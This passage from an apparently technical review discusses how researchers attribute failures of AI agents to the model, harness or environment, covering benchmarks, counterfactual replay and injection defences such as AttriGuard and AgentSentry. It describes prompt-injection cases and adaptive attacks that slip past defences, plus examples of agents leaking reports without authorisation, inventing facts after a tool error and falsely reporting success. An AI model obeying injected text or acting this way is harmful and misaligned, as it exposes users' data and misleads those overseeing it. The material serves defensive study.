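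When the source was a malicious user, GPT-5.4 identified it correctly 73.8% of the time and a large Qwen model 83.6%, although the Qwen model's overall accuracy was only 7.7%. When the source was a malicious tool, both were almost never right, and AgentDoG's guard model was right 24.0% of the time. In one case where someone had tampered with a tool's description, all four models shown correctly labelled the run unsafe, but most attributed the problem to the user or to unreliable information. A company that used such a model to sort its incidents would badly undercount faulty tools.

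Scores were higher on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 500 trajectories. *AgentDoG* reports that its guard model correctly named the source in 82.0% of unsafe cases, against 41.6% for GPT-5.2. The same kind of procedure had generated both the guard's training data and the test, though with different tools. On the larger benchmark, the two models scored 46.8% and 29.5%. Li and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 new trajectories from their generator, which raised its accuracy at naming the source from 6.6% to 32.2%, nearly level with GPT-5.4.

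These results suggest that part of the skill is learning the labelling conventions. The training carried over to records of real agents, where the small model's accuracy at spotting unsafe runs rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. But that test didn't require the model to identify the source of a failure, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at doing so outside the generator's own scenarios.

*AgentDoG* also tries to find the particular step that led to a harmful action. It scores step i by how much adding that step to the record raises the log-probability of the action:

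Δ_i = log π(action | steps 1 … i) − log π(action | steps 1 … i−1)

In the payment example, the guard model gave high scores to the search for contacts, the list of three names and the agent's assumption that the user meant the coworker. Before safety training, the same model ranked the payment confirmation above that assumption, even though the confirmation came after the payment and can't have caused it. The trained model's scores are more sensible. However, π in these tests is the guard model, which may not react to the same text as the agent under investigation did.

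### Failures without an attacker

Relatively few benchmarks test for failures that come from the agent itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks by what puts pressure on the agent to misbehave. Thirteen plant malicious content in the environment, nine rely on interactions between several agents, and four use harmful requests from the user. Six test the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. The other eight use structural pressure, where nobody attacks the agent but the task gives it a reason to break a rule. The clean email run belongs in this last group, since the slow attachment reader makes the forbidden route attractive. AgentDoG, ATBench and JANUS have no such category and would attribute the run to the agent alone.

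The same study ran twelve models on four benchmarks, one using harmful requests, two using injected content and one using structural pressure. It compared the four safety rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every ranking is identical and 0 if there is no agreement. The result was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. So a model's rank on one of these tests did not predict its rank on the others. Differences in the source of pressure can't fully explain the disagreement, because the benchmarks also differ in their tools and scoring, and two of them share a source.

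Defences can also be specific to one source of failure. Xiong and colleagues tested Sandwich Defense, which was designed against prompt hacking. On a benchmark of injection attacks, it cut the attackers' success rate from 16.6% to 10.9%. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, where the danger often lies in poor planning, the failure rate was 84.2% without it and 84.4% with it. The guard model they trained on failures of all three origins lowered the rates to 5.4% and 7.5%.

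Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, leave out attackers altogether. Their benchmark has 596 trajectories, averaging 24.0 steps, in which the user's request is harmless, the tools are valid and nobody has tampered with the results. In 430 of them the agent still does something with potentially serious consequences, such as paying the wrong person or disclosing private notes. Most of the trajectories are synthetic, but 60 are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents. The benchmark sorts failures by which of five constraints the agent violated:

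- **Goal:** the user must have authorised the action. An agent violates this if it books a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison.
- **Capability:** the system must support the action. An agent with read-only access violates this by trying to edit a document.
- **Factual:** claims about the world need evidence. An agent violates this by quoting a price of $90 when the tool returned $120.
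- **Procedural:** required checks must come first. An agent violates this by sending a transfer before confirming the account and amount.
- **State:** the agent must keep track of what has happened. An agent violates this by reporting that an email went out when the mail tool returned an error.

If a step seems to violate several constraints, annotators check them in that order to find the direct cause. Forwarding the report in the clean run is a goal violation, because nobody authorised sending it outside the company. That label is more useful to a developer than "inherent agent or LLM failures", the label AgentDoG would apply to all five examples in the list.

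HINTBench sets three tasks. A model must decide whether a trajectory is unsafe, find the risky steps and the constraint that each violates, and then repeat the second task with twelve narrower subtypes. A predicted step counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the true one. The table gives F1 scores on the synthetic trajectories, and the last two columns also require the correct type of violation.

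| | Safe or unsafe | Step and constraint | Step and subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in the scheme | 91.0 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 44.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.6 | 14.3 | 10.7 |

As on ATBench, models notice that something went wrong much more reliably than they identify what it was. Letting Claude and GPT models reason longer made little difference. Existing guard models, used with their standard prompts, did poorly even on the first task. The best of them scored 53.2, and two versions of AgentDoG's guard classed most of the safe trajectories as unsafe. When Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe trajectory right after its first risky action, no model scored above 64.4. A monitor meant to interrupt a run would have to work from such partial records.

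The human scores may be higher than they would be on ordinary logs. Three annotators first voted on whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate trajectories. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept only trajectories that all three accepted, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

The environment can contribute to a failure even when there is no attacker. In one HINTBench example, an agent looks up a hotel's address and the tool returns a timeout error. The agent then invents an address and tells the user that the hotel is confirmed to be on the beach. HINTBench labels this a factual violation, which is fair because the agent should have reported the error. But if the lookup had worked, the agent would probably have given the real address, as it did for another hotel a moment earlier. The failure required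 both the timeout and the model's tendency to make things up.

### Model, harness or task

A developer often wants to know which component to repair. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) notes that failures often stem partly from the harness. It sorts the harness's responsibilities into seven layers so that a developer can trace a failure to the layer that needs work. The developer then edits things like prompt templates, tool descriptions and configuration files, and leaves the model unchanged. For the email assistant, the developer could make the harness require the user's confirmation before any file leaves the company. That would stop the leak in both runs, but it would only mask the model's tendency to take the shortcut.

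Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, look for repairs in the wider environment. They studied 142 failed runs on five kinds of work, including airline bookings and medical records. They broke each task into subtasks and marked the first one that went wrong, ignoring slips that the agent corrected itself. This produced six failure modes:

- failing to find the necessary data
- losing track of where it is in the environment
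- making errors when processing tool results
- breaking the rules of the domain
- not following the user's instructions
- running out of turns or tokens

Song and colleagues then modified the environment to prevent these failures. For example, they had ordinary software rank flights by price and check whether the rules allowed a change, so the agent no longer had to. Across three OpenAI models, such modifications raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average, with no change to the agents. Failure to follow the user's instructions was the only failure mode without a direct remedy in the environment.

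These gains don't show that the environment was at fault. An agent that misreads a list of prices has made its own error, even if sorting the list would have prevented it. The best place to fix a failure can therefore differ from its source, so labels chosen to guide repairs shouldn't be treated as findings about the model.

A coding agent may fail a benchmark task because its solution is wrong, or because the task itself has a defect, such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or a broken test environment. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked people to attribute failures on a software engineering benchmark to agent limitations or task defects, and found very high agreement (kappa of 0.929). They then built an automated judge and tried it with three models, each with three levels of access, from reading text to running code in a sandbox. The best combination, GPT-5.2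 Codex with full access, reached a kappa of 0.833.

That is far better than any model did at naming sources on ATBench, but the question is narrower, and a judge that can run the tests has evidence that no transcript contains. Such access didn't help every model equally. Weaker judges consistently blamed the task too often and came up with plausible excuses for the agent, which would be a problem for a developer who uses the labels to select training data.

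### One label for two causes

A scheme that gives each failure one source label needs a rule for failures with several causes. Li, Luo and colleagues tell annotators to choose the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition and, if several labels are plausible, the one most central to the chain of events. In an injection, the attacker's message always comes before the agent's response, so the first part of the rule favours labelling the message as the source, however easily the agent is fooled. JANUS has the same bias, since it classifies a failure by where harmfulness first emerges. HINTBench has the opposite bias, because it assumes an environment without attackers and looks only for the agent's errors.

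This hides the difference between agents A and B from the previous section. If the stranger's message is in the log, any leak by either agent would normally be labeled "indirect prompt injection". The label fits A, which almost never leaks without the message, but B leaks nearly as often without it. If a company counted all of B's leaks as injections and installed a perfect injection filter, most of them would continue.

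Environmental labels also cover failures in which the agent did nothing unusual. For example, the forged notice that would deceive any assistant would get the label "unreliable or misinformation". A failure with an environmental label can therefore receive any of the three verdicts. The verdict is environment-induced for the forged notice, joint for A, and dispositional for B if B leaks as often in other mailboxes.

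Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can miss a second cause. Wang and colleagues do too, and suggest allowing several labels. With two labels, an annotator could record both the stranger's message and the agent's readiness to obey it. But someone reading one of B's logs would be tempted to record the same pair. An incident report could therefore list the suspicious content and the suspected tendency as separate hypotheses until someone reruns the agent without the message.

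## Re-running the agent instead of reading the transcript

Re-running an agent takes time and money, so it would be convenient if a careful reader could find the cause of a failure in the log. Researchers have mostly tested whether readers can name the step at which the run went wrong, which is a narrower question than whether the agent or its environment caused the failure.

### Judges on Who&When and its successor

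Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. A language model acting as judge reads a log and names the responsible agent and the decisive error. According to *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a step is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct action and the system continues from there, with everything earlier unchanged. The judge should name the earliest such step, but it reads only the log and does not re-run the system. When the benchmark came out, the best judge named the right step about 14% of the time, according to Shah.

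Scores have risen since. Jin and colleagues compared recent methods on the two parts of Who&When and on *Who&When Pro*, a successor with 12,326 failed runs. The figures are the percentage of runs in which a method's first choice was the labelled step.

| | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, handcrafted | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Best prompted language model | 39.8 | 24.1 | 63.6 |
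| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

Jin and colleagues propose a method called ReCast. It runs the log through a language model, records the model's internal activations at each step, and trains a small network on labelled failures to recognise the decisive step.

The high scores on Who&When Pro need careful reading because its planted errors may be recognisable from their wording alone. The benchmark's builders replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, planted an error there and let the agent continue, so they know which step they spoiled. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. The classifier also found it in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another system. That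 second system supplies more than half of the benchmark's text runs, so much of ReCast's 91.4% may come from similar cues, although Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast.

In the first of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained two open models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

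The AFTraj benchmark mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. A similar word-counting classifier located 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Scores on planted errors are therefore a poor guide for a developer investigating a real incident, especially if the judge was trained on planted errors.

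Incomplete logs make the task even harder. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites the TraceElephant benchmark, on which attribution improved by up to 76.5% when judges saw the agents' inputs and execution context as well as their outputs.

### Labels tested by restarting the agent

All of these benchmarks assume that a failure has one decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked this for customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. After each step of a failed run, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the result the customer wanted. Some step made that result impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. By convention, the decisive step in these cases is the one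 where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. On three sets of runs made up mostly of these failures, always picking the last step, without reading the transcript, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

An agent can also lose a task that a better agent could still have rescued. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore measured the agent's own prospects at each point. They define the value of a history h_t as

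V(h_t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with its remaining budget of steps

If an agent solves a task 60% of the time, V, its chance of success from the current step, starts at 0.6 and ends at 0 in a failed run. The decisive step is where V falls the most. To estimate V after step t, Shen and colleagues rebuilt the working environment as it stood then, gave the agent its own history up to that point, and let it finish at least eight times. Doing this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

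They also had four OpenAI models read the same logs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The models picked 95 different steps, and the agent's estimated chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better, picking 10 steps, of which 5 showed no fall. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step one of the models had picked lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

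The figure of 7 in 188 may slightly understate the judges' accuracy. Shen and colleagues often had only 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, so they could easily have missed a real drop of ten points, and the location of the decisive step was uncertain in many runs. But large drops would usually have shown up, and only 4 of the 95 steps had one of 20 points or more. A judge can also be right that a step was a mistake even if V stays level there, because when an agent makes the same mistake in most of its runs, making it again lowers V very little.

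### The ActBench check

Patterns across thousands of logs can mislead even if every label is correct. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version with an attack. They asked which kind of content carries the successful attacks.

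Of the 266 pairs that could be classified, 225 (84.6%) placed the attack in a response from an outside service, and 41 placed it in a local file, the agent's memory or a tool description. Service responses carried a similar share of the 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9%. That share largely reflects how the benchmark's designers wrote the tasks, so it isn't evidence that agents are particularly susceptible to attacks from services. Attacks succeeded in 57.9% of runs when they came through a service and in 56.5% when they came from a local source.

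Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack. The odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Since the interval includes 1 (no difference), the data don't show whether either route is more dangerous. The tasks also differed in ways other than the route. Even in the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones. A fair test would deliver the same attack in the same task and change only the route.

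### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a tool for running such tests on a single trajectory. It treats the run as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes and random noise. The variables are the contexts, actions and observations of the agent loop. A function written by the investigator then scores the outcome, for example as 1 if the report left the company and 0 if it didn't.

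An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable by hand and leaves the other equations unchanged. The agent then makes every later decision again. Because those decisions are random, the tool continues the run many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. The tool offers five interventions, shown here with the email assistant.

| Intervention | What it changes at step k | Example |
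|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws the action again from the same context | Let the assistant decide again after reading the stranger's message |
| Action | Sets the action | Make it read the next ten pages |
| Observation | Replaces a tool result | Return the stranger's message without the instructions |
| Context | Edits the history | Delete an earlier remark that the attachment reader is slow |
| Policy | Swaps the model from this step on | Let agent C take over |

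Resampling is the null intervention because the investigator changes nothing, so any difference between runs is due to chance. If the leak rate falls a lot, the outcome was not yet determined at that step, but if the assistant leaks every time, something earlier had already determined it.

Resampling one step also redraws all the later ones, which complicates the results. Suppose the assistant lists the messages in step 1, decides between forwarding and reading in step 2, and carries out its decision in step 3. It chooses forwarding 40% of the time, and did so in the run under investigation. Resampling step 3 leaves the leak rate at 100%, because the decision is already in the context. Resampling step 2 cuts the rate to 40%. Resampling step 1 also cuts it to 40%, even though listing the messages was harmless, because the assistant then makes the step 2 decision again.

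Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, this is step 2. After that step, having the agent decide again no longer prevents the failure. With too few continuations, the interval for a small effect at a late step can include zero, and the rule will then attribute the failure to an earlier step.

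The rule also identifies only one step as the cause when the failure required two. Shah tested this on a simulated process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability that works out at 30%. Resampling the first step of a failed run redraws both steps and cuts the failure rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 percentage points. Resampling the second leaves the first step's error in place and cuts the rate to 30%, an effect of 70 points. These effects add up to 161 points, although the failure rate can fall by only 91 in total. The rule would identify only the second step.

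For such cases, the tool estimates a Shapley value for each step by adding the steps in many random orders, as we earlier added the agent and the message. To add a step, the tool fixes it to what the agent actually did and resamples the steps not yet added. The two necessary steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to their exact value of 0.455, and an irrelevant third step received about 0.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models with known answers. The estimators recovered those answers, but real agents have longer histories and less tidy dependencies. The methods also don't cover tools with real side effects, because actions such as issuing a refund or sending an email can't be undone before a re-run.

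Resampling also can't locate the cause of a failure in which chance played no part, because it shows only where chance decided the outcome. If an assistant forwards the report every time the attachment reader is slow, redrawing any step leads to the same leak, so no step appears to have an effect. Shen and colleagues' agent failed 28 of 150 coding tasks in all eight attempts, and they excluded those tasks because a success rate of zero can't fall any further. The most strongly dispositional failures are therefore the ones that resampling can't explain. For these, an investigator has to change the observation, the context or the model. Two such changes, replacing the stranger's message and swapping in a comparable agent, also provide the comparisons needed to judge whether a failure is environment-induced, dispositional or joint.

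*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the action intervention to repair failed runs. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). However, the researchers executed the corrected version only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. On the arithmetic and web-search benchmarks, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so most of the repairs still rest on a model's judgment about text. Even an executed repair doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. For example, cancelling the assistant's email at the last moment would stop the leak, even though the assistant had decided at an earlier step to send it.

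### What a faithful replay has to restore

All of this assumes that an investigator can return to step k. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should freeze the run at that point, change only the part of the history that the claim mentions, and let the same agent continue. Freezing a run means saving the environment, such as files and databases, and the running program, including its open connections and random-number generator, neither of which a text log contains. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank re-execution as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed. They also warn that an investigator can't reconstruct hidden state or changing outside services from text history.

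Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a saved state can easily be incomplete. They used a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, 5% or 20% of the time, and replaced the model with a fixed script to remove the model's own randomness. They saved 24 mid-run states and compared hashes, short fingerprints that change if the saved data change. Every copy had the same hash as its original. Yet when they restored the copies and started them with the same random seed as the live run, the copies behaved differently from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the 20% rate.

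The environment used a stream of random numbers to decide which tool calls would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state partway through a run, the saved data didn't include the position in that stream, so the restored copies started the stream again from the beginning. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference between the copies and the live run, and so did rebuilding the state by replaying all the recorded actions from the start.

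Comparing copies of the same state would have missed the problem, because all five copies restarted the stream at the same wrong place and so always matched. Comparing final results would have missed it too, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the result never differed. Nobody has yet measured whether a mismatch like this changes what a real model does, but it plausibly could. If the email assistant's attachment reader timed out in the original run but worked in the re-run, an investigator who had also deleted the stranger's message would mistake a change caused by the working reader for an effect of the deletion.

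Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask for a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the live run when nobody has edited the history. They found no reported certificate for any of the earlier methods they examined, including Shah's. The form of the certificate depends on the claim. Comparing two runs event by event requires exact agreement, while comparing failure rates requires only that the rates for restored and live runs differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

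Exact agreement between runs may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. A setup they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

Shen and colleagues came close to this standard in their coding study. They re-executed the recorded commands and compared each result and the changed files with the original. Of 94 runs, 70 matched throughout. They discarded the other 24, which had printed values that vary from run to run. Discarding these runs keeps mismatched states out of the measurements but limits the results to repeatable tasks.

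Even when an edited run starts from exactly the same state as the original, it soon diverges from it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. They removed the valid action an agent had chosen to see whether it would now invent one. It did in only 38% of cases, and the original and edited runs were no longer comparable after a single step. On live websites, investigators can usually compare how often runs fail, but not the runs step by step.

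### Changing what the agent remembers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to change a history. The assistant that noted on Monday that the conversion service belongs to the company, and relied on the note on Friday, can illustrate all of them:

- An investigator can heal the history by correcting the note. If the leak rate falls, the false claim contributed.
- The note can keep its wording but have a different stated source, such as the user instead of the assistant itself. This tests whether the assistant trusts the claim because of where it seems to come from.
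- A placebo of the same length, such as a note about office hours, shows whether the leak depends on what the note says or only on how much text there is.
- An investigator can inject the error into the memory of an assistant that never made it. If the new assistant leaks too, the note can cause leaks without the rest of Monday's history.

The stated source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), who took wrong claims from mathematics and logic problems and moved them, word for word, between the model's own thoughts and text from a user, a tool or memory. Changing only the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The tasks were short, and the experiment measured whether the model corrected the claim, not whether it solved the problem. Still,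 two logs with the same false sentence may need different explanations, depending on where the agent thought the sentence came from.

Placebo histories can have large effects too. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, one model cooperated only 6.9% of the time in a repeated game. When the researchers replaced much of its record with invented cooperative rounds, keeping the length the same, it cooperated 97.4% of the time. So the length of the record can't have caused the low cooperation.

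An agent's earlier actions can also change the environment it works in later. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fix several bugs in the same repository, one after another. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the repository was reset to a correct version before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited it as earlier attempts had left it. On later bugs, 48% of failures were attributed to what the agents inherited. As with Monday's note, whether a developer blames the environment or the agent depends on how much of the series they look at.

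Editing only the record wouldn't have undone this damage. If an investigator changes the record to say that an earlier fix was correct but leaves the broken code in place, the record contradicts the agent's files. Such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent is told, in a situation that couldn't have arisen naturally. To measure the full effect of the earlier error, the investigator has to re-run the agent from a point before the error, or change the record and the files together.

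### What this very run would have done

Re-running an agent after a change shows what it tends to do under that change. After an incident, people often ask about the one run that went wrong, for example whether a leak would have happened without a particular message. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two questions differ. An intervention changes one variable and makes new random draws, while a counterfactual keeps the draws from the original run. Working out a counterfactual takes three steps: infer from what happened which random draws could have produced it, make the change, and compute the result with those same draws.

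Without the stranger's message, a fresh run of agent B leaks 30% of the time. Working out how many of B's leaks with the message would have happened anyway also requires a model of how chance affects B's choices. In a common model, each possible next token gets a score from the language model plus a random number, and the token with the highest total is chosen. In the simplified case where B makes a single choice between forwarding and reading on, any random draw that leads B to forward without the message also leads it to forward with the message.

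With only two options, this model of chance implies monotonicity, the assumption behind the earlier figure of 14% for B's probability of necessity. The counterfactual answer therefore depends on an assumption that the failure rates can't confirm.

Applying the method to individual tokens causes another problem, because it always makes the token the model actually produced more likely in the changed situation, even if that token now means something else. Pona and colleagues give the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The agent hid from the bear, so we should expect it to be cautious again, but the token-level method predicts that it is more likely to face the lion. Similarly, if the assistant opened "message 3" in a mailbox and an investigator deletes the stranger's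 message, the number 3 may now refer to a different email.

Pona and colleagues instead describe each action by its meaning, for example as cautious or courageous. They infer the luck behind that description, predict the description in the new situation, and then choose among the actions that fit it. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works with commercial models. On a text-game benchmark, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original behaviour better than the token-level method. But someone has to choose the descriptions, and if the only two were "leaks" and "doesn't leak", an investigator couldn't distinguish an assistant that obeyed the stranger from one that wanted a faster attachment reader.

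Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the randomness, give the same probabilities as an intervention. Re-running the agent can therefore rule out any set of counterfactual answers that averages to the wrong rates, but it can't show which of the remaining sets is correct. An investigator who reports a single probability of necessity for one leak should also report the range that the failure rates allow and the assumption used to narrow that range to one number.

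## Removing injected content to see whether the action survives

An investigator can test whether planted text caused an agent's action by removing the text and letting the agent choose again. Finding the text in a log isn't enough to show this, because agents often read an injected instruction and ignore it, and an agent that fails soon afterwards might have failed anyway. The result depends on what replaces the text and on what counts as the same action.

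Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark that distinguishes content that caused an agent's action from content that was only present. It has 1,351 trajectories, of which 532 end in an unsafe action, 410 in a refusal and 409 in an action that serves the user's task. Each has a label that identifies one earlier part as the primary cause. In one example, a tool result contains an injected instruction, but the agent still completes the user's task. The label identifies the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distractor.

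### Scoring the parts of a trajectory

Chen and colleagues tried two simple methods of finding the cause. The incremental method, which AgentDoG uses, scores each part of the trajectory by how much adding it raises the log-probability of the final action. The leave-one-out method deletes one part from the full trajectory and records how much the log-probability falls. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's top-ranked part matched the label.

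| Final action | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's task | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| Unsafe | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Refusal | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| All | 36.9 | 53.7 |

Both methods do worse when the cause lies further back. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% when anything came in between. One likely reason is that the agent's own steps repeat what it has read. Suppose the email assistant reads the stranger's message, writes down a plan to forward the report, and then forwards it. Deleting the message leaves the plan in the record, and the plan alone makes forwarding likely.

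These scores measure agreement with labels that language models produced and humans reviewed, without re-running the agents. Chen and colleagues accept that some trajectories have other plausible explanations, so a method may sometimes be right where the label is wrong.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, go down to single sentences. They use the incremental method to find the most influential parts, then score each sentence s in those parts by adding two quantities. One is how much the log-probability of the action a drops when s is missing from the context C. The other compares the log-probability given s alone with that given the whole context. The whole-context terms cancel, which leaves

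score(s) = log π(a | s alone) − log π(a | C without s)

A sentence scores highly if the action is likely given that sentence alone but not given the rest of the context without it. In one case, a user asks an assistant to read an email about a project, and text in the email gets the assistant to send the user's address to an outsider. The method picks out the email from the other parts of the run, and the injected command from the other sentences in the email.

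This method can also reveal influences that nobody planted. A financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential part of its history was the user's report that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself.

In 93.75% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. But there were only eight trajectories, all written for the study, and the annotators also judged by reading. Both studies measure how likely the recorded action becomes after an edit. They don't let the agent act again, so they can't show what it would have done instead. They also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

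### Weakening the commands and keeping the facts

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, works with commercial models because it only looks at what the agent does. It was built to stop injections during a run, but its central step is an attribution test. The test asks whether a tool call is intent-supported (justified by the user's task) or observation-driven (the product of too much influence from untrusted material). To make this measurable, He and colleagues define the control effect of the observations on a call c:

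CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

H is the agent's actual context, and H⁰ is an ideal version in which the observations still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. The control effect is the natural log of an action's probability in H divided by its probability in H⁰. If the agent forwards a report 40% of the time in H and 5% of the time in H⁰, the control effect is log 8, or about 2.1. The control effect is close to zero for a call that the user's task fully supports.

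Building H⁰ by removing whatever makes the call likely would be circular, because finding that text is the purpose of the test. AttriGuard therefore rewrites the observations by general rules that take no account of the call under test. A language model does the rewriting at one of three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences.
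2. It turns direct address into a report, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says this.
3. It weakens claims that an action is required, so that a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

AttriGuard then has the agent choose only its next action again from the rewritten context, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Otherwise the two runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons, and a mismatch would not show whether the injected message had caused the original action.

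In AttriGuard, a call survives if the agent proposes it again. The new call must use the same function, but its arguments don't have to match exactly, since an agent rarely words an email the same way twice. If the arguments match apart from formatting, the call survives. Otherwise, a second language model reads the user's task and both versions of the call and decides whether the original is still consistent with the task. The harness blocks calls that don't survive and tells the agent to continue with the user's request.

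He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on two benchmarks, mainly AgentDojo, which simulates office, chat, travel and banking work. None of the fixed attacks succeeded. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks than without the defence and used about twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks of one kind succeeded at rewriting level 1 and none at levels 2 and 3. Requiring exact matches also stopped every attack, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%.

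Fixed attacks are a weak test, because a real attacker can adapt. In a further experiment, an automated attacker knew how the defence worked and could try 200 versions of an attack on each of 61 tasks. It beat AttriGuard on 6.6% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against three other defences. Allowing 500 attempts didn't raise the attacker's success rate against AttriGuard.

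In all the attacks that got through, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker had stripped the commands from its text until it only hinted that the site had more information. The agent still visited the site, since looking something up is a reasonable step in many tasks. An agent that acts on such a weak hint is largely following its own habits, so the test was arguably right not to attribute the visit to a command.

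In *AgentSentry*, a rival group, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), ran AttriGuard with three other models on AgentDojo and found more errors. On average, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of tasks that contained no attack. The two tests aren't fully comparable because He and colleagues excluded 62 attacks as outside the scope of their defence. These included attacks that aim only to change the agent's written answer, and Zhang and colleagues counted at least some of that kind.

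The main difficulty for attribution is that an action can survive the rewriting even if the user didn't want it. Survival shows only that the commands in the mailbox weren't needed. Agent B, from the earlier example, forwards the report in 30% of runs where the mailbox has no message from a stranger. When it forwards the report after reading such a message, the call will often survive the rewriting, and AttriGuard will treat it as intent-supported and let it through, even though the employee asked only for a summary and company rules forbid sending the report out.

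### The email assistant in four cells

AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, also varies the user's task. Before the agent acts on each tool result, the defence compares the four combinations of keeping or masking the user's task and keeping the tool result as it is or removing its commands. This two-by-two experiment is easiest to follow in an idealised form where masking replaces the task with something neutral, such as opening the mailbox and waiting.

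In the email example, the first cell includes both the task and the stranger's message, and the assistant forwards the finance report. This is the incident under investigation. The table gives the most informative results for the other three cells.

| Task kept, message cleaned | Task masked, message kept | Task masked, message cleaned | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|
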